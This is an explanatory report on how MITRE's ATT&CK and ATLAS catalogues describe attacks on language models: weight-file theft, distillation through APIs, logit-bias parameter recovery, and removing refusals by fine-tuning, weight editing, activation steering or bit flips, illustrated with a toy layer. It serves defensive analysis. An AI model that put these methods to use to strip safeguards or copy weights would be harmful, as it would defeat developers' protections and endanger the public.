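# Can attack-technique catalogues describe attacks on a language model's weights and activations?

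## How attack-technique catalogues work, and what attacks on weights and activations are

A technique catalogue is a public, numbered list of things attackers do, sorted by purpose. It gives security teams a common vocabulary, so an analyst who writes "T1003.001" in an incident report and a company that sells a detector for T1003.001 mean the same act. The best-known catalogue is ATT&CK (Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge), which covers intrusions into computer networks. MITRE, an American not-for-profit research organisation, maintains both ATT&CK and a newer catalogue, ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems.

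Large language models are an awkward subject for such lists. A model is a file of numbers and a program that calculates with them. People can copy, retrain or edit the file, and whoever controls the program can interfere with the calculation partway through. None of this looks much like breaking into an office network. But security departments already use the catalogues to plan tests and compare products. MITRE (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which more than 80 per cent of North American organisations rated ATT&CK "critical" or "very important" to their security operations. It therefore matters in practice whether the format can describe attacks on the inside of a model, and the answer depends a good deal on what MITRE designed the format to do.

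### Why MITRE built ATT&CK

ATT&CK came out of a long-running exercise. In 2010 MITRE opened a research environment, FMX, inside a working part of its corporate network, where one team played the intruder and another hunted for it in the logs. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) explains that the exercises assumed the intruder had already got in, because the aim was to get better at noticing intruders inside the network. MITRE measured success by how well the defenders detected behaviour that real groups were known to show. Both teams needed a list of that behaviour, which became ATT&CK. The first version, from September 2013, dealt mainly with Windows networks. MITRE published ATT&CK in May 2015 with 96 techniques under nine tactics.

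In this vocabulary, a tactic is the attacker's purpose at one stage of an intrusion. A technique is a method that serves that purpose, and a sub-technique is a more specific form of the method. A procedure is what a particular group did on a particular occasion, including the tool it used. The entries include procedures as examples.

Most of ATT&CK's content comes from public reports of incidents. MITRE also includes some offensive research that attackers seem likely to adopt, but Strom and colleagues argue that relying on incidents keeps out theoretical techniques that nobody is likely to encounter. They also deliberately chose a level of detail between that of broad models of an attack's life cycle, whose stages are too general to connect with any particular log or setting, and that of databases of software flaws, which are too specific to show what the attacker wanted. At this level, defenders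 can match an action to the sensor that would record it or the countermeasure that would stop it.

The catalogue has grown a great deal. Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and 44 mitigations in its main part, Enterprise, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Separate parts cover phones and industrial control systems. The release also adds techniques that concern AI. Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study site for security exams, counts nine additions and mentions prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that an AI system will read.

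### One intrusion, entry by entry

Suppose an intruder has administrator rights on an office worker's Windows computer, and a network administrator logged on to it this morning. When someone logs on, Windows keeps their credentials in the memory of a process called LSASS (Local Security Authority Subsystem Service). The intruder runs ProcDump, a legitimate Microsoft utility, to write that memory to a file, and then runs a tool called Mimikatz on the file to extract the credentials. The intruder can use these to log on to other machines.

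ATT&CK classifies the purpose of this step as the tactic Credential Access. The method is the technique OS Credential Dumping (T1003), which MITRE's *OS Credential Dumping* (2017) lists for Windows, Linux and macOS. The specific form is the sub-technique LSASS Memory (T1003.001). Its entry, MITRE's *OS Credential Dumping* (2020), lists nearly eighty groups, campaigns and programs that have dumped credentials this way or can, including the attackers who cut power in Ukraine in 2016.

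The entry links to a method for detecting the intruder. MITRE's *Detection of Credential Dumping from LSASS Memory via Access and Dump Sequence* (2025) describes a process that doesn't normally access LSASS requesting full access to it, followed shortly by the appearance of a dump file or a change to a registry setting. Each event has its own log record. Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool, records event 10 when one process opens another and event 11 when a process creates a file. MITRE suggests setting a time window between the events, for example five minutes, and listing exceptions for antivirus programs that access LSASS legitimately. Because this method looks for behaviour instead of known malicious programs, it can still catch an intruder who swaps ProcDump for the ordinary Windows Task Manager, since the intruder still has to open the process and still leaves a file.

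MITRE lists seven mitigations for the sub-technique. One is Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects the stored secrets, though MITRE warns that it is off by default and does not stop every kind of dumping. Another is to give each machine's local administrator account a different password, so that a stolen one gives access to only one machine.

The whole arrangement works because the passwords sit on a computer that the victim owns, configures and logs.

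### What ATLAS adds

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) uses the same format. Its master record dates from October 2020 and its first entries from May 2021. This report discusses the entries in release 2026.07, the July 2026 data file from MITRE (2026); release 2026.08 has since appeared. Fourteen of the 16 ATLAS tactics cross-reference a tactic in ATT&CK, but the two catalogues have begun to differ even on these tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April announced that ATT&CK had split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, while ATLAS still has Defense Evasion as a single tactic.

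The two tactics without a counterpart are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers ways of gaining access to a model, from sending it questions over the internet to knowing everything about its internals. An attacker may not need to break in, since the model may be publicly available. AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack on a model by training a stand-in to practise on, poisoning the target model, or crafting inputs that will cause it to make errors. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this preparation offline, which makes it difficult to mitigate.

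An ATLAS entry looks much like the ATT&CK entries it is modelled on. The most obvious entry for weights is Poison AI Model. Its description covers changing a model's weights directly, training the model on poisoned data and fine-tuning it further. PromptRiskDB, an independent website that republishes ATLAS data, lists five mitigations linked to this entry.

| | ATT&CK entry | ATLAS entry |
|---|---|---|
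| Number | T1003.001 | AML.T0018.000 |
| Name | LSASS Memory | Poison AI Model |
| Parent technique | OS Credential Dumping | Manipulate AI Model |
| Platforms | Windows | Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI |
| Evidence of use | Nearly eighty named groups, campaigns and programs | Maturity label: Demonstrated |
| Linked mitigations | 7 | 5 |

The platform field changed meaning between ATT&CK and ATLAS. In ATT&CK, it identifies the operating system or service the attacker is working in. In ATLAS, it identifies the kind of AI (predictive models that classify, generative models that write, agents that act), with "Enterprise" for techniques that belong to ordinary computing. A model on its developer's servers and a copy on a stranger's laptop therefore have the same platform in ATLAS, although the developer can monitor only the first.

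The maturity label is also new with ATLAS. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced it in September 2025 to describe the evidence behind a technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means someone, typically a red team (testers who play the attacker), has made it work against a realistic system. "Realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident. Manipulate AI Model, the parent in the table, is labelled Realized, but of its four sub-techniques only Embed Malware, which hides ordinary malicious code in a model file, has that label. Poisoning a model's weights is labelled Demonstrated, so the parent's label does not mean that ATLAS records real incidents of weight tampering.

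ATLAS also has case studies, which list the techniques used in an attack, in order. One, reproduced by PromptRiskDB, describes a red-team exercise against a Microsoft Azure service. The team gathered information about the target model, entered the network with a valid account, and found and took the model file and its training data. It then used its copy of the model to craft inputs that the model would misjudge. Finally, it checked that the attack worked on the live service through an exposed interface.

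Nearly all of those steps touch the victim's machines, so the login, the search for the file, the transfer and the final queries could show up in the victim's logs. The team crafted the inputs with the model running on its own hardware, so that step could not appear there.

### Weights and activations in one small layer

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which multiplies and adds. One very small layer is enough to show where an attacker can intervene.

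Suppose a request reaches the layer as two numbers. A harmful request arrives as (2, 1) and a harmless one as (0, 1). The layer has four weights in two rows:

- first row: 2, −1
- second row: 0, 2

The layer computes its first output by multiplying each incoming number by the matching weight in the first row and adding the results. For the harmful request, this gives 2 × 2 + (−1) × 1 = 3. The second row gives 0 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 2. These outputs, 3 and 2, are the activations. Suppose the model refuses whenever the first activation is larger than the second. It then refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one, whose activations are −1 and 2.

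The model file contains the weights, which stay the same for every request. Activations change with each request, and the program normally discards them once it has the answer. Real models have billions of weights in dozens of layers, with further steps between them, and they produce a refusal word by word through all of these layers and steps rather than by a single comparison. The same distinction between stored weights and temporary activations still applies.

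Training sets the weights. The developer's program runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. Fine-tuning continues this process on a finished model with a smaller set of examples. Developers teach refusal largely by training the model on harmful requests paired with answers that decline them. Refusal is therefore a tendency spread through the weights, and no separate mechanism in the model enforces it. Many developers also add filters, separate programs that read requests or answers and block some of them. The trained behaviour and the filters together are the model's safeguards.

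Further training can undo what earlier training added. Fine-tuning the small model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers will lower the first activation. If each round lowers only the top-left weight, by 0.2, then after three rounds that weight is 1.4, the first activation is 1.8, and the model answers the harmful request.

An attacker can get the same result in other ways. Subtracting the harmless request's activations (−1, 2) from the harmful one's (3, 2) leaves (4, 0), so the two kinds of request differ only in the first activation. In a real model, researchers average over many requests of each kind and call the resulting difference a refusal direction. An attacker who knows this direction can rewrite the weights so that the layer never produces anything along it, which here means setting the first row to zero. The attacker can also use steering, which leaves the weights unchanged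 and has the program subtract a number from the first activation each time the layer produces it.

Even a hardware fault can change a weight. Computers usually store weights in a format in which the number 2 has exactly one bit switched on, so flipping that bit in memory turns a weight of 2 into 0.

| What the attacker does | Activations for the harmful request | Result | Model file on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
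| Nothing | 3, 2 | Refuses | Intact |
| Fine-tunes (top-left weight now 1.4) | 1.8, 2 | Answers | Changed |
| Edits the weights (first row now 0, 0) | 0, 2 | Answers | Changed |
| Steers (subtracts 2 from the first activation) | 1, 2 | Answers | Intact |
| Flips a bit in memory (top-left weight now 0) | −1, 2 | Answers | Intact |

The model still answers the harmless request in every row, so someone who tried it on everyday questions would notice nothing. The last column shows how the methods differ for a defender. Comparing the model file with a known good copy would reveal the fine-tuning and the editing, but not the steering, which happens in the running program, or the flipped bit, which exists only in memory.

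Fine-tuning, editing and bit-flipping are weight-level attacks because they change the weights. Theft is also a weight-level attack, although it leaves the original weights unchanged. The attacker takes the file or works out the weights from the model's answers, and ends up with a copy or something close to one. Steering is an activation-level attack.

### Where the attacker stands

Which rows of the table are open to an attacker depends on where the attacker is, and so does the chance that anybody notices.

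Most people use a model through an API, an interface through which programs send requests to the owner's computers and receive answers. An API user can't see the weights or activations and can choose only the input, but that can still help an attacker. If clever wording made a harmful request arrive at the small layer as (1, 1) instead of (2, 1), the first activation would be 1 and the model would comply. This is a jailbreak. It belongs to neither class of attack above, because the layer still calculates as its developer trained it to. ATLAS lists this kind of access as AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040). The owner can log the requests, limit their number and close the account. Some owners also sell fine-tuning through the API, which lets customers change weights without seeing them.

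MITRE designed ATT&CK to describe attackers such as an intruder on the model owner's servers. With enough privileges, the intruder can read the model file and send it out, replace it with an altered one, or change the program that runs the model so that it subtracts 2 at the right moment. These actions leave traces that the owner may miss, such as an unusual account opening a very large file, a burst of outgoing traffic, or a file that no longer matches its reference copy.

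An attacker may also hold a copy of the weights lawfully. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, and anyone who downloads them can carry out every attack in the table on private hardware, with no time limit. The developer's external filters run on its own servers, so they aren't included in the download. The developer receives none of the requests made to the downloaded copy and has no account to close.

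ATLAS has entries near this position. Under Acquire Public AI Artifacts (AML.T0002), it has a sub-technique, Models, for attackers who download public models. MITRE describes the download mainly as preparation, in which the attacker looks for a model the victim uses, or a similar one, to tailor an attack. Under Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044), MITRE describes an attacker who knows the architecture and all the parameters and who may take the model away to work on it where detection is hard. Read literally, this description covers anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model. MITRE nonetheless labels the technique Demonstrated and not Realized, presumably because it has in mind access to a model that somebody else is running.

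Both catalogues, then, rest on the assumption that an attack has a victim and leaves traces on the victim's system. The definitions of the ATLAS tactics support this reading, since they are addressed to a defender and refer to "your network", "your AI environment" and "your AI systems and data".

The assumption has exceptions. ATLAS and ATT&CK both have a Resource Development tactic, which covers what attackers buy, build or steal beforehand, usually out of the victim's sight. MITRE concedes that some staging happens offline. Strom and colleagues also allow for techniques that nobody can detect or mitigate, as long as the entry says so. But in all these cases the unseen work leads up to an attack on an organisation's system, where a defender has another chance to stop it. Someone who trains the refusals out of a downloaded model and then asks it for help with a poison has finished tampering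 with the model before any harm begins, and the person harmed may never have run an AI system. Examining the individual attacks should show whether a catalogue entry can still be useful in such a case.

### The four questions

Every attack case below ends with answers to the same four questions.

1. Is there an entry?
2. Does it separate attacks that need different defences?
3. Does its tactic fit the attacker's aim?
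4. Does it give defenders something to do?

For the first, an entry counts if its description covers the act, whatever name it uses. A passing mention in an entry about something else counts for less, because an analyst classifying an incident would have to know where to look.

The second is MITRE's own test for what earns a separate entry. Strom and colleagues ask, among other things, whether the new behaviour calls for different detection or mitigation from its neighbours. Process injection, in which an intruder hides code inside a program that is already running, gets its own technique because related methods leave different evidence and call for different countermeasures. MITRE folded SQL injection, which smuggles commands to a database through a badly written web form, into a broader technique about attacking public-facing applications, because its many variants can be detected with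 the same logs and prevented by the same careful programming. By that standard, a catalogue can put two attacks on a model under one number if the same defence works against both, though the small layer suggests that it often will not.

On the third question, ATT&CK can place the same act in different parts of the catalogue depending on the intruder's reason for it. Strom and colleagues put deleting files to cover tracks under Defense Evasion (a tactic ATT&CK has since split) and deleting files to do damage under Impact. A defender who knows the aim can guess the next step. An attacker who targets a model may want to own a copy, get forbidden answers, or make someone else's model misbehave. The last aim is by far the easiest to find among the 16 tactics of ATLAS.

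The fourth question has to be asked separately for each position, because advice that helps in one may not help in another. Checking a model file against a reference copy is a sensible precaution for a company that serves the model to customers. It doesn't stop someone who alters their own copy, because they already know the file has changed.

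## Copying a model: stolen weight files, imitation through an API, and recovered parameters

"Model theft" can mean three different acts. An intruder can take the weight file from the owner's computers. A customer can ask a model many questions and train another model on its answers, which is called imitation. A customer can also calculate some of the weights from the scores an API returns, which is called parameter recovery. Imitation and parameter recovery are forms of model extraction because they work through queries. All three acts leave the original model unchanged, so comparing it with a reference copy won't detect them.

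### Stealing the file

A weight file is expensive to produce but cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. A thief also needs the architecture, or how the layers fit together, but RAND considers that harder to keep secret than the weights and thinks a thief might infer it from the file. With both, the thief can run the model without filters or monitoring and can train away its safeguards.

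Suppose the thief sends an engineer at an AI company a link to a fake login page, logs in with the password the engineer enters, and searches the servers for the model. ATT&CK has an entry for each step: Phishing, Valid Accounts, and File and Directory Discovery. The thief then has to get the file out. The largest models take up terabytes, and one terabyte takes about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits a second. To avoid setting off an alarm, the thief can send the file in small pieces, which ATT&CK lists as Data Transfer Size Limits. The same steps would work for stealing other large files, such as an unreleased film.

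The defences are mostly familiar too, but two properties of weights help the owner. Their size makes theft easier to notice. The owner's programs use the weights constantly, but hardly any need to read out the whole file, so RAND recommends interfaces that let programs calculate with the weights without being able to copy them.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 ways of getting at a model's weights. In *Picking AI's Brain*, the law firm Hogan Lovells reports that these fall into nine categories. The first two are running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials, and ATT&CK routinely covers both. RAND rated each method's feasibility for five grades of attacker and set out five security levels for defenders. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states in its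 summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

RAND consulted ATT&CK, ATLAS and a taxonomy from NIST, the American standards institute, but didn't arrange its list by any of them because it wanted to focus on weight theft and spare readers outside the security industry unnecessary terminology. Its choice therefore isn't evidence that ATT&CK lacks the techniques.

RAND also went beyond the public incident reports that ATT&CK mostly relies on. It included a method if most of the experts who commented on it judged it "nascent but likely", or if several testified that it had happened in secret. RAND counts only one definite publicly known, irreversible leak of a leading model's weights, and arguably a second, citing press reports about Meta in March 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024.

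RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) applied the same framework to the know-how behind models and listed 44 methods of attack. Someone can give away an insight in a short conversation or by leaving it on a screen. A weight file, by contrast, is stored in a known place and has to be taken out over a network or on a drive, which is a large part of why ATT&CK describes its theft so well.

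### Imitating a model through its API

Imitating a model does not require a break-in. Engineers call the method distillation and routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. They send a large model, the teacher, many thousands of questions and save the answers. They then train a smaller model, the student, on the questions and answers, so that it gives more probability to each word of the saved answers. After enough examples, the student will also answer new questions much as the teacher would.

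The student can differ from the teacher in size and architecture, and none of its weights need to match the teacher's. Imitation therefore copies the teacher's behavior, not its weights, so it barely counts as a weight-level attack.

In February 2026, the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to US senators about Alibaba in June; the law and security site Lawfare gives the dates. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) extends the accusations to seven companies.

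| Disclosure | Company | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 across all three companies |
| February | Moonshot AI | Not given | Over 3.4 million | As above |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | As above |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
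| September | Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one proxy network |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one operation |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

These figures can't simply be added up, because the June letter and the September post cover some of the same weeks at Alibaba.

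Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies used proxy services, which resell access through large numbers of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic closes. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. The campaigns were recognizable because variations on a single prompt, harmless in itself, arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic traced the traffic to particular companies using IP addresses, request metadata and other technical clues. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

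Some of the methods in the September post would not produce such an obvious pattern. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented its answers as their own models' work, and saved exchanges for training. Those requests would cover many subjects because they came from real customers. SenseTime's training material included transcripts of other people's use of Claude, bought from data vendors. Xiaomi and Zhipu used Claude to grade answers as well as to generate training material.

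Other American companies reported the same problem. Google disclosed an attack that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others in a February memo to a House committee, according to written testimony by Mahmood. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies estimated that billions of tokens had been taken since 2024.

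None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded by the time TechInformed published its article. Alibaba had not answered the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper reported on the June letter (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who said that distillation is common across the industry and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called similar accusations in an April White House memo "pure slander".

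The numbers come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China. But it says that industry partners confirmed some of the attributions, and the agencies have since made similar accusations. Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, told a Senate committee that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies. The evidence that the campaigns happened seems strong, but it is much less clear how much they improved the Chinese models. Anthropic reports that in its own research distillation brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but that research didn't measure what Alibaba or Moonshot gained.

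### Calculating weights from output scores

In parameter recovery, an attacker tries to obtain the weights themselves. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an ordinary customer could calculate the last layer of a commercial language model, apart from one ambiguity. The attack was the first to extract precise information about the inside of such a model through its API.

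A language model chooses its next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. It computes the scores by multiplying a list of activations, the hidden vector, by the weights of its last layer. The attack is possible because the length of the hidden vector, called the model's width, is much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, have widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

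A toy model with six tokens and a width of two produces the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (−1, 3) from three prompts.

| Token | Last-layer weights (secret) | Scores, prompt 1 | Scores, prompt 2 | Scores, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| E | −1, 1 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| F | 2, 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 |

The attacker sees only the three columns of scores. Every score for prompt 3 is twice the score for prompt 1 minus the score for prompt 2. For token A, that is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1. The attacker can find the multipliers 2 and −1 from tokens A and B alone, and the same multipliers give the correct scores for the other four tokens. Every further prompt will also produce a column that is a mixture of the first two, because any hidden vector of two numbers is some mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The width is therefore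 two, since only two columns are independent out of the six that would be possible with six scores per column.

Let W be the last-layer weights, with one row per token and h columns, where h is the model's width. Let H hold the hidden vectors for n prompts as its columns. The collected scores are then Q = WH. The rank of Q, which is the number of independent columns it has, can't exceed h. It equals h when W and H both have rank h, which in practice only requires enough varied prompts and a model that uses its full width.

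The attacker also learns most of the information in W. The first two score columns together are W multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix, so token A's row comes out as (1, 3) instead of (1, 0), and the other rows are mixed in the same way. The attacker can't undo the mixing from scores alone, because a model with the mixed weights and suitably adjusted hidden vectors would give identical scores.

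Real models round their numbers, so no column is an exact mixture of others. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed singular values, which measure how much the scores vary in each independent direction, and looked for the point where these drop to the level of rounding error. For Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at almost exactly that number. The method was off by at most one for five of the six open-weight models tested. For the sixth, the smallest GPT-2, it gave 757 instead of the official width of 768, and further analysis showed that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

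Commercial APIs didn't return complete lists of scores. OpenAI's returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it also let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to any token's score. Together, these features let an attacker work out the missing scores relative to the top one. In the toy model, prompt 1 gives token F the top score of 4 and token D a score of 0. If an attacker adds 10 to D's score, it rises to 10, and the API now reports both tokens. Converting scores to log-probabilities shifts them all by the same amount, so D is still 6 above F. Subtracting the 10 shows that D's real score is 4 below F's. Repeating this for a few tokens at a time fills in the whole column, with each score measured relative to F's.

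OpenAI let the researchers try this on five of its models. Finding the width of *ada* (1,024) took fewer than two million queries and cost about $1, and recovering its last layer cost $4. For *babbage*, with a width of 2,048, the same steps cost $2 and $12. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that the results were correct and asked the team not to publish them. The team didn't extract the last layers of the GPT-3.5 models, but estimated that doing so would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

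OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The researchers suggest several remedies, such as removing the logit bias, refusing requests that combine it with log-probabilities, and adding noise to the scores. Each would make the API less useful to legitimate customers, some of whom use the bias to control what the model writes. Refusing the combination also wouldn't have stopped the attack completely, because the researchers found ways to recover scores from the bias alone, by adjusting it until a different token ranked first. This raised the cost of the attack roughly tenfold.

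The attack recovers only the last layer. Earlier layers include steps other than simple multiplication, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack past them. They also saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing the last layer. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies the theoretical question of whether an attacker can efficiently steal a whole model of a simpler, idealised kind by querying it.

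### The ATLAS entries

In ATLAS, MITRE covers file theft in two sentences under Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025). It says that attackers may take AI artefacts by traditional means and refers the reader to ATT&CK's Exfiltration tactic. The referral is right, since ATT&CK already covers exfiltration in detail. ATLAS adds entries for two earlier steps, Discover AI Artifacts and AI Artifact Collection.

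MITRE's description of Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) covers only imitation, although the name suggests any kind of extraction. The attacker queries a private model repeatedly, collects its outputs, and uses them as labels to train a separate model that mimics it. Carlini and colleagues trained no such model and didn't end up with a working copy. An analyst would have to classify their attack under the parent technique, Exfiltration via AI Inference API (AML.T0024), which covers taking private information through an API more generally.

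MITRE describes Train Proxy via Replication (AML.T0005.001), a form of Create Proxy AI Model (AML.T0005), in almost the same words as Extract AI Model. An attacker who trains a proxy uses it to develop inputs that will also fool the original, whereas an attacker who extracts a model wants the copy itself, for example to avoid paying for each query. The evidence also differs, with MITRE labelling Extract AI Model "Realized" and Train Proxy via Replication only "Demonstrated".

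AI Intellectual Property Theft (AML.T0048.004) is a sub-technique of External Harms and describes a loss, whatever method caused it. MITRE notes that training data is expensive to collect, and that someone who has stolen a model can use it without limit and without paying its owner.

On 30 March 2026, five weeks after Anthropic's first post on the distillation campaigns, MITRE added the technique AI Service Proxies (AML.T0008.005) to ATLAS. It covers buying access through resellers and cites the post as a source. ATLAS also has a case study of the February campaigns, which PromptRiskDB's *Model Distillation Campaigns Targeting Anthropic Claude* reproduces with seven steps and seven techniques. According to the threat-intelligence site OffSeq, the agencies mapped the conduct in their September advisory to ATLAS but also identified new techniques, including evading regional restrictions and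 exploiting subscriptions.

### When imitation breaks only the terms of service

Much of what Anthropic describes would count as an attack by anyone's definition, including the use of stolen credit cards, stolen API keys and invented identities. But suppose a company in a country where Anthropic does business opens one account in its own name, pays its bills, and trains a model on Claude's answers although the terms forbid it. The resulting model might be just as good, and Anthropic's commercial loss just as large. Yet the company hasn't broken into anything or lied about its identity, and Anthropic supplied every answer in return for payment.

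Anthropic reserves the term "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns to replicate a model's capabilities without authorisation, so the term would not obviously cover a customer who distils openly. The law and policy journal Just Security similarly says that distillation is often legitimate, and that the February campaigns were adversarial because they involved fraudulent accounts, evasion and the circumvention of defences. Tian's defence that everyone distils is fair with regard to the training method, but it doesn't address the charge about fake accounts.

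ATLAS doesn't settle the matter. MITRE describes API access itself (AML.T0040) as "legitimate access", and nothing in Extract AI Model depends on how the attacker obtained the account. The description fits the paying customer's conduct as well as it fits Alibaba's. Technique catalogues normally describe what attackers do without implying that everyone who does the same is an attacker. ATT&CK, for example, lists how intruders use ProcDump, which system administrators also run for good reasons.

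It seems sensible to call imitation an attack when someone gets the answers by deception or by evading a block, and a breach of contract otherwise. An analyst who writes only "AML.T0024.002" in a report loses this distinction. The analyst could keep it by adding the entry for proxies, or the one for establishing accounts, with a note on any false identities.

### The four questions

ATLAS has an entry for stealing weight files and another for imitating a model through its API. The file-theft entry leads to much fuller entries in ATT&CK. Parameter recovery fits only the broad parent technique, AML.T0024.

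ATLAS rightly separates file theft from attacks that use an API, since they need different defences. It doesn't properly separate imitation from parameter recovery, although the two have little in common for a defender.

| | File theft | Imitation | Parameter recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | An exact copy | A different model that behaves similarly | The width and the last layer |
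| What the owner might notice | Unusual file access, a very large transfer | Similar prompts from many accounts | Many requests that use biases or ask for scores |
| Most useful defence | Access control | Account monitoring | Limits on output scores |

Removing the logit bias option would have stopped the 2024 attack but not imitation, which needs only the model's text output. Monitoring for coordinated accounts might expose a campaign like Alibaba's but miss a single customer spending $4. By MITRE's test, then, parameter recovery should have a separate entry. The best argument for waiting is that nobody is known to have used it maliciously and the providers have already responded, but ATLAS created its maturity labels partly to list techniques with no known malicious use.

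The Exfiltration tactic fits an attacker who wants the weight file or the numbers in the last layer. It fits imitation less well, because MITRE defines the tactic as stealing data from the victim's network, whereas the owner of an API sends out the answers deliberately. MITRE does distinguish the two aims an imitator might have, because it has a separate entry for using a copy as a stand-in. The entry for AI Intellectual Property Theft leaves out RAND's main worry, that a thief can use a powerful model for any purpose. An analyst could record this under a neighbouring entry, Societal Harm, but MITRE's example there is a different kind of harm, children seeing vulgar content.

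ATT&CK gives defenders measures against file theft. For imitation and parameter recovery, ATLAS's general mitigations include limiting the number of queries a user can make and giving less detail in the outputs. Giving less detail is good advice against parameter recovery. A query limit does less against imitation than one might expect. The campaign in Anthropic's June letter averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, which an ordinary busy customer could easily exceed. A limit would have had more effect at the later peak of Alibaba's activity, when the operators were sending roughly 800 a day from each account, but they could have responded by opening more accounts.

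Anthropic links suspicious accounts to an organisation to act against them together, asks some users to prove who they are, and shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, because the full text makes better training material. These measures only work on accounts and answers that Anthropic controls, so they can't stop someone who buys old transcripts from a data vendor, or a thief who already has the weights and can change them in private.

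## Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards

Further training can remove a model's refusals quickly and cheaply, and it leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. ATLAS covers this attack under several technique numbers, with different tactics and advice for defenders.

### Why a little training is enough

A language model gets most of its facts and skills from a very large body of text. Refusal training comes later and mostly affects what the model does with this knowledge, leaving the knowledge itself intact. Someone who wants to undo refusal training only needs to make a helpful answer more likely than a refusal. The model can already write both, so they don't need to teach it anything about poisons or malware.

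Fine-tuning does this by means of a penalty. For each training example, the program takes the probability that the model gives to the desired answer and computes the negative of its logarithm. If the probability is 1 per cent, the penalty is 4.6. At 90 per cent, it is about 0.1. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write fine-tuning as finding the change Δθ to the weights θ that minimises the total of these penalties:

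−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here uᵢ is the request in example i, aᵢ is the desired answer, and sᵢ is the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the request. The formula is the same whether or not the answers are harmful, so a company that wants its chatbot to write in the house style uses the same procedure as someone who wants a chatbot that never refuses.

Fine-tuning can remove refusal while leaving other behaviour unchanged, as the layer with four weights shows. Fine-tuning lowered only its top-left weight, from 2 to 1.4. That weight multiplies the first incoming number, which is 0 for the harmless request, so that request still produces the same activations. The change also affects harmful requests that were not in the training set. One such request, with incoming numbers (2, 1.1), used to produce activations of 2.9 and 2.2, so the model refused it. It now produces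 1.7 and 2.2, so the model answers.

Real models don't keep refusal and ability so neatly apart, so researchers have to measure how much of each is left after training.

### The 2023 experiment

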